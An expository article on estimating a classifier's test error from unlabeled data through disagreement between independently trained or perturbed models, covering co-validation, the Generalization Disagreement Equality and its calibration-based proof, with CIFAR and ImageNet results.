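# Estimating Generalization Without Labels from Disagreement Between Retrained or Perturbed Models

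## How can unlabeled data say anything about a model's errors?

Label-free methods estimate how well a trained model will generalize to new data without using the correct answers for that data. Normally, an evaluator runs the model on labeled examples and counts the mistakes. These methods need only the inputs. They measure how much the model's predictions differ from those of a second model, which may come from a separate training run or from a slight change to the first model's weights.

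*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) illustrates supervised classification with a machine that decides whether a photograph shows a cat. The training algorithm receives labeled photographs, drawn independently from one distribution, and picks a function from pixels to answers. The training error is the share of those photographs that the function gets wrong. The test error is the share of new photographs from a stated distribution that it gets wrong, and the generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. Researchers also define the gap using loss, a graded penalty that depends on how much probability the model gave to the right answer.

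A deep network has a very large number of adjustable weights, often far more than there are training examples. Training starts from random weights and uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a small random batch of examples and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch fastest. Practitioners commonly continue until the network classifies every training example correctly. Training error is then zero, so the gap between test and training error equals the test error, which is why Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, could treat the two as equivalent. When training error is above zero, the two differ. A network with 0% training error and 8% test error has a gap of 8 points, while one with 20% training error and 22% test error has a gap of only 2 points but is a much worse classifier.

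Training error alone reveals very little about how a model will do on new data. Nagarajan recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. An overparameterized network reached zero training error on the true labels and did well on new images. It also reached zero training error on random labels, but then did no better than guessing on new images. Classical theory doesn't help much, because a standard bound limits the gap between training and test error only to the order of √(p/m), for p weights and m training examples. Once p exceeds m, this is no tighter than the obvious limit of 1.

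According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), on the order of ln(1/δ)/α² fresh labels are enough to estimate a model's inaccuracy to within α with probability at least 1 − δ. But halving α takes four times as many labels, and labels are often scarce.

### Outputs, distances and seeds

For each input, a classification network computes one number per class, z₁ to z_C. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k) for each class k by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Two models can predict different classes, or the same class with different probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the predicted classes differ. KL divergence compares the two models' full probability distributions, p and q, and is defined in nats as KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k). It is zero only if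 p and q are equal.

These measures can rank the same cases differently. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The models disagree, but the divergence is only 0.08 nats. If one model instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.55 and 0.45, the models agree, but the divergence is 0.54 nats. Johnson and Zhang (2023) point out in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* that counting disagreements amounts to rounding every output to full certainty before comparing. They expect the two measures to differ most on harder data, where models rarely become confident.

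Repeated runs give different models because training is random. The random seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and any random alteration of the images. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that in an early "chaotic" phase, even extremely small perturbations reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This effect fades quickly as training goes on. We can therefore think of a training procedure (architecture, data, optimizer and settings together) as a distribution over models, from which each run draws one. Older work instead studies sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from the trained solution.

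### Two classifiers and ten inputs

Suppose two classifiers each get three of ten inputs wrong on a task with two classes. They disagree only where one is right and the other is wrong, because two wrong answers must be the same when there are only two classes. They therefore disagree on six inputs if they share no errors, four if they share one, two if they share two, and none if they share all three. The disagreement rate ranges from 0 to 60%, even though each classifier's error rate is 30% in every case.

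In general, let ε be the error rate of each classifier and s the share of inputs that both get wrong. Each classifier is wrong on its own on a share ε − s of the inputs, and with two classes these are exactly the inputs on which they disagree:

disagreement = 2ε − 2s

For unequal error rates, ε₁ + ε₂ takes the place of 2ε. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, wrote the same relation in terms of agreement in 2014. Unlabeled data give the left-hand side and nothing else. It equals ε only when s = ε/2, that is, when half of each classifier's errors are shared. (With three errors each that would take one and a half shared errors, so on the ten inputs the equality could hold only as an average over many runs.)

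Half is a large share of mistakes for two classifiers to have in common. If their errors were independent, the joint error rate s would be ε², so two classifiers with 10% error would share a tenth of their mistakes and disagree on 18% of inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of language models that judge the same true-or-false claims. They write the joint error rate as the product of the two error rates plus a term for the correlation between errors. When the error rates are equal, this gives s = ε² + rε(1 − ε), where r is the correlation. Setting s to ε/2 gives r = (1 − 2ε)/(2 − 2ε), which is about 0.44 at 10% error and 0.29 at 30%. The definition of disagreement gives no reason to expect r to be near these values.

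With more than two classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree. The formula then becomes 2ε − 2s + u, where u is the share of inputs on which the models make different mistakes, and the possible range is still 0 to 2ε. The size of u depends on how often wrong answers coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 language models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. When both models were wrong, more accurate models chose the same option more often, even after a regression controlled for shared developers and architectures. Shared architecture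 also raised the rate, which is a concern for any method that compares two runs of one procedure.

A mistake that both models make in the same way adds nothing to the disagreement rate. Collecting more unlabeled inputs doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. Every estimator must therefore assume something about how often errors coincide. Platanios and colleagues explain this by counting equations. N binary classifiers give 2^N − N − 1 observable agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, but these depend on 2^N − 1 individual and joint error rates, so there are always N fewer equations than unknowns.

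If three classifiers err independently and each beats chance, their pairwise agreement rates determine their error rates. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. But three copies of one model always agree, so the same formula gives them an error rate of zero, whatever their true error rate. Since independence seldom holds in practice, Platanios and colleagues instead chose, among the infinitely many solutions consistent with the agreement rates, the one with the least dependence between errors. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two real data sets. Minimal dependence is a weaker assumption than independence, but it could still be wrong on other data sets.

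*Toward a theory of Evaluability* proves this point formally. In its setting, an evaluator has a labeled sample, fresh unlabeled inputs and permission to query the model on further inputs. To estimate the model's inaccuracy, the evaluator needs at least as many labeled points as the VC dimension of the class of functions being considered, no matter how many unlabeled points are available. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

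Logical contradictions can sometimes reveal errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs jointly accepted were false, and contradictions certified at least 11% without labels. This method misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

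### Where the second model comes from

The most demanding option is to train the second model on new data from the same distribution, which requires another training run and another labeled training set. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) does this with disjoint training sets, so the comparison includes differences caused by the training sample. Someone with only one labeled set has to split it in half, and the result then describes models trained on half the data. If there are enough labels for a second training set, they could instead be used as a test set.

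Jiang and colleagues keep the training data and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, the order of the examples, or both. This takes another training run but no new labels. One would expect two such models to share more mistakes than models trained on different data, since any oddity in the training set affects both.

Getting a good average over runs takes a lot of computation with either kind of retraining. To separate the variation between runs on the same data from the variation between training sets, Johnson and Zhang trained 32 models for every combination of settings in their CIFAR experiments, eight on each of four disjoint training sets. For ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection, they trained sixteen models per combination.

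Perturbing a trained model's weights avoids retraining. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) searches for the weight perturbation, up to a fixed length, that changes the output probabilities most, measured by expected KL divergence. The search takes K gradient computations on unlabeled inputs, with K chosen in advance. *TPV* (Arpit, 2025) instead averages the squared change in outputs over small random perturbations.

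Perturbing a model avoids retraining, but it only explores the neighborhood of one solution, whereas retraining samples from all the solutions that the training procedure can reach. Arpit also shows that, for small perturbations with mean zero, the expected squared error of the perturbed model is the prediction variance plus the squared distance between the original model's outputs and the truth. The second term is the original model's own error, which can't be computed without labels. The decomposition gives no reason for the variance to track test error, so any such reason has to come from experiments or a further assumption.

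### Co-validation

Dasgupta and colleagues had already bounded error rates from pairwise agreement in 2001, under the assumption of independent errors. In 2004 Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, asked what follows if only the training samples are independent. They worked with two classes and argued input by input. Let e_x be the probability that a freshly trained model gets input x wrong. Two independently trained models disagree on x when one errs and the other does not, which has probability 2e_x(1 − e_x). Averaging over inputs gives

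d = 2e − 2E[e_x²]

where d is the expected disagreement rate and e the expected test error. This is 2ε − 2s again, in expectation, since e_x² is the chance that both models fail on x. Independent training samples do not make s equal to ε². Some inputs are hard for nearly every run, and the more difficulty varies from input to input, the further E[e_x²] rises above e².

It can never fall below e², so d/2 ≤ e − e², and solving for e gives

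(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ e ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2

A disagreement rate of 10% means the test error is between 5.3% and 94.7%. The lower bound is useful, but the upper bound is never below 50%, and an evaluator usually already knows that the error is lower than that.

The lower bound can be far too low when a learner is stable but inaccurate. A learner that always outputs the same constant function has no disagreement, so the bound is zero however often the constant is wrong. Madani and colleagues therefore used the larger of the lower bound and the training error as their estimate. They conceded that this estimate could still be too low for a learner that memorized its training set and output a constant everywhere else, but it did not tend to be far too low for the ordinary learners they tried.

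Their experiments used support vector machines, a standard classifier of the time, on newsgroup posts, Reuters news articles and four data sets that were not text. They split the labeled examples in half, trained a model on each half, measured disagreement on the unlabeled remainder and averaged over thirty splits. When the labeled examples were a random sample, the disagreement-based estimate was too low, and cross-validation, which trains on part of the labeled data and tests on the rest, was more accurate. The disagreement-based estimate was much more accurate than cross-validation under active learning, where an algorithm picks the most informative examples for labeling. Those are often the hard ones, so cross-validation overstated the error. In that setting, the disagreement-based estimate was also a better criterion than leave-one-out cross-validation for choosing among twenty support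 vector machines in 18 of 26 experiments, and a worse one in 6.

Co-validation gave a lower bound on the error, and there was no particular reason to expect more. But in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, two networks trained by the same procedure agreed with each other about as often as each was correct. This matches neither of the two natural guesses, which they illustrate with a pair of networks that are each right on half the inputs of a ten-class problem. If each network is an independently noisy version of the truth, the two should agree on much less than half the inputs. If networks from the same procedure tend to make the same predictions, they should agree on much more than half.

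## Does the disagreement between two trained networks match their test error?

On small image datasets, the disagreement rate between two trained networks is usually within a few percentage points of their test error if both classify all their training data correctly. The match is closest when the networks learn from separate training sets. Networks that share a training set disagree somewhat less often than they err. On ImageNet, where researchers often stop training well before the training error reaches zero, disagreement has been a much less accurate estimate of test error.

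### Two runs and an error bar

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, describe a simple procedure for anyone who has one labeled training set and a supply of unlabeled inputs (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). With the error bar included, it has four steps:

1. Train the network, then train it again on the same data with the same settings and a different random seed.
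2. Run both networks on n fresh inputs from the distribution of interest and record the class that each one predicts.
3. Count the inputs on which the two predictions differ and divide by n. This disagreement rate, d, is the estimate of test error.
4. Compute the standard error of d, which is √(d(1 − d)/n).

The standard error measures how much the disagreement rate d would vary if the evaluator kept the same two networks and drew a new sample of inputs. On the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, a disagreement rate of 0.307 has a standard error of √(0.307 × 0.693/10,000) ≈ 0.0046, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.009. The standard error is a larger fraction of the estimate when disagreement is rare. At a rate of 0.02, it is 0.0014, or 7% of the estimate.

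More unlabeled inputs reduce this sampling error, but the disagreement rate still varies from one pair of runs to the next, and its average over many pairs may still differ from the average test error.

In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, networks that differed only in their initial weights had an average disagreement rate of 0.307 and an average test error of 0.337. The disagreement rate had a standard deviation of 0.022 between runs, almost five times the sampling error. For someone who trains a single pair, variation between runs is therefore a larger concern than the number of inputs.

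The difference of 0.030 between the two averages is too large to be noise, so it is a bias. Averaging over 100 networks removes most of the variation between runs, which leaves mainly the sampling error of the difference. That error would be largest if mistakes and disagreements never fell on the same image, and even then it would be only about 0.008, just over a quarter of the observed difference.

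### Separate training sets

Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured that agreement matches accuracy for certain classifiers and distributions. They didn't specify which ones, but tried a range of both. In each experiment they trained two classifiers on separate random subsets of the data until neither made any training errors, then compared their predictions on the test set.

The networks were ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer design for images. Each was trained on at most 25,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Networks trained on fewer images were less accurate and agreed less often, but their disagreement still matched test error even when that error was high.

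Disagreement also approximately matched test error for kernel machines and decision trees, which are not neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with the training examples and giving similar ones more weight. Nakkiran and Bansal tried several of these on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and some of the results deviated slightly from equality. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features. They grew each tree until every branch ended in a single training example, and compared pairs of trees on 92 tasks from the UCI collection of public datasets, averaging over 100 random splits of each. For the nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns an input the label of the most similar training example, they proved that the match holds under some additional assumptions. The match is therefore not specific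 to deep networks or gradient descent.

The two-run procedure does not work for kernel regression when both runs use the same data. Kernel regression involves no randomness, so the two runs give the same classifier and a disagreement rate of zero, whatever the test error. A useful second model requires new training data.

The match also holds only on average, not image by image. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 5,000 pairs of kernel machines with 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, then estimated how often a classifier was right about each test image and how often two classifiers agreed on it. Averaged over the test set, these two frequencies differed by only 0.8 percentage points. On individual images they differed by an average of 13 points, but in both directions, so the differences nearly canceled. An evaluator can therefore use disagreement to estimate the error rate on a whole dataset,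 but not how likely a classifier is to be right about a particular image.

### One training set, two seeds

To find out whether a change of seed can stand in for new training data, Jiang and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **All different:** the two networks learn from disjoint halves of the training data and start from different weights.
- **Different data:** the networks learn from disjoint halves but start from the same weights.
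- **Different initialization:** the networks see the same data in the same order but start from different weights.
- **Different order:** the networks see the same data and start from the same weights, but the examples come in a different order.

They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained a simpler convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits). They trained the ResNet18s until the networks classified all or nearly all of the training examples correctly.

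Jiang and colleagues found that two networks with the same training data disagreed at a rate close to their test error. They had expected the networks to make largely the same predictions, with negligible disagreement. The table gives their averages over 100 ResNet18s in each condition, with 10,000 training examples.

| What differs | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
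|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.679 | 0.695 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Initialization only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.681 | 0.595 |
| Order only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.679 | 0.588 |

Disagreement overstates test error by 1 to 2 points when the two networks are trained on separate data. When they share training data, it understates the error by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on CIFAR-100. The results are similar whether the networks differ in their initial weights or in the order of the examples, and Jiang and colleagues saw similar behavior when both differed.

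The formula 2ε − 2s + u, where s is the share of inputs that both networks get wrong and u the share on which they make different mistakes, helps explain the shortfall. It equals twice the error, minus the share that both get wrong, minus the share on which both give the same wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the last two shares sum to 32% of the images when everything differs and 37% when only the initialization does. On CIFAR-100, the sum rises from 66% to 77%. So networks with the same training data share more mistakes, but the increase on CIFAR-10 is small.

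These figures come from one configuration per dataset. Across the configurations that Jiang and colleagues tried, test error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate with separate data, and 1.0 to 1.3 times with shared data. With shared data, a disagreement rate of 10% between two seeds would therefore suggest a test error of 10% to 13%. The ratio varies, so multiplying by a fixed constant would not reliably correct for the difference. In the table, the ratio is about 1.10 for CIFAR-10 and 1.15 for CIFAR-100, and finding it for a new dataset would require labels.

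Disagreement still approximately matched test error when labeled data were very scarce. With only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, test error reached 50% to 60%, and disagreement stayed roughly within 10% of the error for networks trained on separate data and 30% for networks trained on shared data. Fully connected networks on MNIST deviated more than other networks when trained on the whole training set, but their disagreement approximately matched test error with 2,000 examples.

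### Ranking similar networks

Someone choosing between training configurations only needs to rank them correctly by test error. To see whether disagreement gives the right ranking, Jiang and colleagues varied five settings of the ResNet18: width, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size, and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). This was a harder test than varying the size of the training set, because most of these changes had only mild effects on test error.

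They reported R² and Kendall's τ. R² is the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit to disagreement accounts for. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of configurations that disagreement puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, R² was between 0.94 and 1.00 in the four conditions, and τ was between 0.81 and 0.95.

These numbers overstate how well disagreement tracks test error, because they pool networks trained with and without augmentation. Augmentation presumably shifts error and disagreement together, and two well-separated clusters of points give a high correlation even if the order within each cluster is poor. The correlations were lower within each group alone, especially for runs that differed only in the order of the examples. For those runs, R² fell to about 0.73 and τ to about 0.6, so disagreement ranked roughly one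 pair of networks in five in the wrong order. Runs that differed only in initialization did better, with R² around 0.9 and τ of 0.65 and 0.77 in the two groups. For runs trained on different data, R² stayed above 0.96 and τ at 0.89.

The conditions that rank networks best mostly use up half the labels, but an evaluator can train more pairs instead. For unaugmented networks that differed in initialization, Jiang and colleagues compared one pair per configuration with the average of four. Using four pairs improved the correlation only slightly, but it cut the average relative deviation between disagreement and test error from 11% to 3%. Averaging removes random variation between runs but not any bias they share, so the bias in this experiment must have been well below the roughly 9% that the table implies for CIFAR-10. The size of the bias evidently depends on the training setup as well as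 the dataset.

### When training stops before zero error

Nearly all the networks in these experiments had fitted their training data completely. Johnson and Zhang tested networks that varied more in how closely they fitted the data, and measured disagreement between networks that shared a training set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used small residual networks and 4,000 training images. For ImageNet, they used the larger ResNet-50 and 120,000 images, a tenth of the full training set.

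One comparison varied only the learning rate and the length of training. Every network's final model used a running average of its weights, which smooths out the noise of the last few updates. A second comparison also included other settings, with the most variety on CIFAR-10. In both comparisons, disagreement was close to test error on CIFAR-10 but did not quite match it on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

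Johnson and Zhang point out that the earlier studies concentrated on networks with zero training error. On ImageNet, practitioners commonly train for a fixed budget instead, and zero training error did not always give the best performance in Johnson and Zhang's experiments. Their ImageNet training errors fit this account, with a median of 23.5% in the first comparison and 11.3% in the second. Their CIFAR-100 training errors fit it less well, because most of those networks had fitted the data. The median there was 0.1% or less, although some networks had training errors above 50%.

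A more likely reason for the CIFAR-100 result is that the networks shared a training set. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on the same data, disagreement on CIFAR-100 fell about 9 points short of test error, three times the shortfall on CIFAR-10, even though the networks had fitted their training data. The two groups' results may therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

There is also reason to expect disagreement to differ from test error when training error is well above zero, as Nakkiran and Bansal had anticipated. In one experiment, they labeled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects and deliberately mislabeled 30% of the cats as objects. A network that fitted these labels perfectly classified about 30% of new cats as objects, while treating other animals almost normally. Its predictions on new images resembled a fresh draw of the noisy labels. If a second network behaves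 the same way, comparing the two networks is much like comparing the first with the labels, so disagreement should be close to error.

Now suppose that training stops early, or that a penalty on the weights prevents the networks from fitting the noise. In the ideal case both networks call every cat an animal. They never disagree about cats, but 30% of the noisy labels for new cats contradict them both. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore did not expect their conjecture to hold for classifiers that stop short of fitting the training data. (Why a network's answers should resemble a draw of the labels at all is a further question, which Jiang and colleagues answer in terms of calibration.)

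Even if the equality fails, disagreement could still rank networks correctly by test error. Johnson and Zhang judged that the two correlated well in their experiments overall, but the correlation was weak on ImageNet. Kendall's τ was 0.25 across all the networks in the analysis and 0.16 after they excluded those with very high training loss. They also ranked the networks by a rule of thumb that uses no predictions and favors small batches, large weight decay, high learning rates and data augmentation. Its τ was 0.18 across all the networks and 0.19 after the exclusion. On this evidence, training a second ImageNet network to measure disagreement ranks networks very little better than looking at their training settings.

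Disagreement matched test error more closely when Johnson and Zhang took one well-tuned ImageNet procedure and changed only how long it ran. Disagreement fell along with test error for most of training, then rose at the end. Inconsistency, the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, rose along with the generalization gap. Longer training lowered test error while widening the gap, so no single measure could have tracked both.

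### Later uses of the result

Later researchers have generally disputed the explanation for the match more than the match itself. Kirsch and Gal (2022) describe *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* as a reproduction, and they mainly criticize the theory and its practical value. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) cites the approximate equality when it introduces the disagreement rate as a way to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites disagreement between independently trained copies as an accurate estimate of test error on data from the training distribution. Neither citation is a replication, and the direct evidence for the equality still comes mainly from small image datasets.

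*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses disagreement to bound test error without assuming that the two are equal. It compares the network to be deployed with a second network trained on only part of the labeled data. Whenever the deployed network is wrong about an input, either the second network is also wrong or the two disagree, so the deployed network's error is at most the second network's error plus the disagreement rate. The labels held out from the second network's training give a bound on its error, and unlabeled inputs give a bound on the disagreement rate.

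This guarantee holds regardless of how the two networks' mistakes overlap, but it is loose. If both networks have a test error of 10% and the equality holds, they disagree on 10% of inputs. The bound is then 20%, twice the true error, even before adding a margin for sampling error.

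## Why would disagreement equal test error?

On average, two runs disagree as often as each errs if the share of runs that predict a class matches how often that class is correct. Jiang and colleagues gave a short proof of this. It is harder to explain why trained networks should meet the condition, and checking whether they meet it on new data requires labels for that data.

### Easy inputs and hard inputs

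A simple explanation would be that every input is either easy or hard. On an easy input, every run gives the right answer, so error and disagreement are both zero. On a hard input, each run picks one of the K classes at random, so it is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, and two runs differ with the same probability. Error and disagreement would match on every input, and so on average too.

Nakkiran and Bansal rejected this explanation because the disagreement and error rates differ widely on individual images. Jiang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the share of runs that misclassified each test image. If the explanation were right, these shares would cluster at 0 and (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 on CIFAR-10. They did not, and a Beta distribution, a smooth curve on the interval from 0 to 1, fitted them well.

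With two classes, error can exceed disagreement on some images and fall below it on others. Suppose 80% of runs predict class 0 for an image. Two runs then differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, whatever the right answer is. The error rate is 0.2 if class 0 is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. Over many such images, the average error is 0.32 only if class 0 is right for 80% of them.

### Vote shares and calibration

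The vote share v_k(x) of class k on input x is the probability that a random run of the training procedure predicts class k for x. With 100 trained networks, we can estimate it as the fraction that predict k. This uses only each network's predicted class, not its softmax probabilities. Jiang and colleagues treat the whole set of runs as an ensemble that outputs the vote shares of all classes, not just the class with the most votes.

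An ensemble has class-wise calibration if, for every class k and every value q,

P(Y = k | v_k(X) = q) = q

where Y is the correct class of a random input X. For example, among the images that 80% of runs classify as cats, 80% must be cats. Among the images that 5% of runs classify as cats, 5% must be cats.

Class-aggregated calibration is a weaker condition that pools the classes. Let A(q) be the probability that the correct class of a random input has vote share q, and let N(q) be the average number of classes per input that have vote share q. The condition requires A(q) = qN(q) for every q. For example, among all input-class pairs with a vote share of 80%, the class must be correct in 80% of them.

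An ensemble can be calibrated when classes are pooled without being calibrated for any single class. Suppose there are two classes, and 80% of runs predict class 0 on each of 100 inputs and class 1 on each of another 100. If the majority is right on 90 inputs in the first set and 70 in the second, the 80% vote share is too low for class 0 and too high for class 1. Across both sets, however, the majority is right on 160 of 200 inputs, or 80%. The runs' average error rate is 0.26 on the first set and 0.38 on the second, which averages to 0.32, the same as the disagreement rate. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues found that pooled calibration was much closer to ideal than calibration for individual classes.

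Most papers on calibration instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures calibration only for the class with the highest probability. A low ECE does not guarantee that disagreement equals test error. Suppose the vote shares for three classes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on every input, and the correct class is the first on 60% of inputs and the third on the rest. The ECE is zero, but disagreement is 0.48 and error is 0.64.

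### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, if an ensemble has class-aggregated calibration on some distribution of inputs, its training procedure satisfies the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE) on that distribution. Under the GDE, the expected disagreement rate between two independent runs equals the expected test error of one run. Class-wise calibration is also sufficient because it implies class-aggregated calibration.

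For two classes and class-wise calibration, Jiang and colleagues prove the equality separately for each set of inputs with the same vote share:

1. Take all the inputs on which class 0 has vote share q. Two runs disagree when one predicts class 0 and the other class 1, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, class 0 is correct on a share q of these inputs. There, a run errs by predicting class 1, with probability 1 − q.
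3. Class 1 is correct on the remaining share, 1 − q. There, a run errs by predicting class 0, with probability q.
4. The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate.

Every input belongs to exactly one such set, so the two rates also match over the whole distribution.

If 80% of runs predict class 0 and the rest predict class 1 on each of 100 inputs, the disagreement rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. When 80 of the inputs belong to class 0, the error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. When only 60 do, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The disagreement rate stays at 0.32 because it doesn't depend on the labels, so an evaluator who has only the predictions can't tell the two cases apart.

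The proof for any number of classes is no longer. If the correct class has vote share q, a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected test error is the sum of (1 − q)A(q) over all values of q. Two runs disagree on an input with probability Σ v_k(1 − v_k), so the expected disagreement rate is the sum of q(1 − q)N(q). Replacing A(q) with qN(q) turns the first sum into the second. (If vote shares vary continuously, integrals replace the sums.)

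This argument is not specific to neural networks. The runs may differ in their seeds, training data or anything else, and the test distribution may differ from the training distribution, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the test distribution.

The equality holds because, among inputs with the same vote shares, the correct classes occur in the same proportions as the predictions of a random run. A run therefore disagrees with the truth as often, on average, as it disagrees with another run. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, 30% of the training cats were mislabeled as objects, and the network labeled 30% of new cats as objects too. If every run chose the same 30% of new cats, the runs would never disagree about cats, yet they would disagree with fresh labels containing the same noise on 42% of them (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Disagreement between runs can reach 42% only if different runs label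 different cats as objects.

### How far the two rates can differ

Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated. To measure how far they are from it, Jiang and colleagues define the class-aggregated calibration error, or CACE, as the sum of |A(q) − qN(q)| over all vote shares. They prove that

|expected disagreement − expected test error| ≤ CACE

In the example where class 0 has a vote share of 80% but is correct on only 60 of 100 inputs, the calibration error is 0.2 for each class. CACE is therefore 0.4, while error and disagreement differ by only 0.12.

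Jiang and colleagues estimated CACE from the test labels and the votes of 100 ResNet18s, grouping the vote shares into ten bins. The table compares this estimate with the difference between test error and disagreement.

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10 difference | CIFAR-10 CACE | CIFAR-100 difference | CIFAR-100 CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Data only | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
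| Initialization only | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.382 |
| Order only | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.393 |

CACE is two to three times as large when the networks share a training set, and the difference between disagreement and test error is also larger. These networks share more mistakes, so high vote shares overstate how often a class is correct. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly notes that an ensemble that varies only the seed captures the uncertainty due to randomness in training, but not how much the predictions would change with a different training sample.

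The bound is loose. For networks that differ only in initialization, it allows error and disagreement to differ by 0.098 on CIFAR-10, but the observed difference is 0.030. Part of the slack comes from the proof. A(q) and qN(q) each sum to 1 over all vote shares q, because every input has one correct class and its vote shares add up to 1. The differences between A(q) and qN(q) therefore sum to zero, so replacing the weight 1 − q with ½ − q doesn't change the difference between error and disagreement. The weights are then at most ½ in size, which limits the difference to half of CACE, or 0.049 here. The estimate of CACE may also be too high because the number of networks is limited. It was 0.45 with two networks, 0.28 with five and 0.098 with 100.

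Calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, class 0 has a vote share of 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, so the expected disagreement is 0.25. If class 0 is correct on 25% of the inputs in the first half and on none in the second, the expected error is also 0.25. The two are equal even though CACE is 0.35, because the calibration errors at different vote shares cancel.

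### Why one pair is enough

The theorem is about averages over all runs, but in practice a single pair of networks usually comes close to those averages. Jiang and colleagues listed the reason for this as an open question in a talk on their work. A pair of networks is a badly calibrated ensemble, since its vote shares can only be 0, ½ or 1. On CIFAR-10, CACE was between 0.42 and 0.46 for ensembles of two. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires calibration only for the whole population of runs. But the theorem doesn't explain why the disagreement rate varies so little from one pair to the next.

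Part of the answer is probably that the disagreement rate is an average over thousands of inputs, so variation on individual inputs mostly cancels out. The variation cancels only if two runs that disagree on one input aren't much more likely to disagree on most of the others.

Jiang and colleagues also derive a bound on the variation. Suppose no pair of runs disagrees on more than κ times the sum of its two error rates, where κ is between ½ and 1. If the GDE holds, the variance of the disagreement rate is at most

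2κ² × (variance of the test error) + (4κ² − 1) × (expected test error)²

The assumption always holds when κ = 1, because two runs can never disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. When κ = ½, the last term is zero, and the disagreement rate varies less than the test error does. Jiang and colleagues expect κ to lie between these values for real networks, because the networks' mistakes are structured. But the bound grows so quickly with κ that it explains little. For CIFAR-10 networks that differ in everything, κ = 0.55 allows a standard deviation of 0.15, ten times the 0.015 that Jiang and colleagues measured.

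### The objection from circularity

Kirsch and Gal argue that the theorem is less surprising than it looks. Suppose a model assigns a probability p_k to each class and answers by drawing a class at random from those probabilities. If the probabilities were correct, its accuracy would be the average of Σ p_k² over the inputs. Kirsch and Gal call this the predicted accuracy, and 1 minus it is the predicted error. If the probabilities are vote shares, drawing a class at random is the same as using the prediction of a randomly chosen run. The predicted error is then the expected disagreement rate, so the equality between disagreement and test error means only that the model's predicted error matches its actual error.

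From this viewpoint, the proof takes one step. Class-aggregated calibration means that, on a random input, the vote share of the correct class has the same probability distribution as the vote share of the class that a random run predicts, so the two shares have the same mean. The mean vote share of the correct class is the accuracy, and the mean vote share of the predicted class is 1 minus the disagreement rate. Kirsch and Gal conclude that this notion of calibration is so strong that the equality of disagreement and test error follows almost at once.

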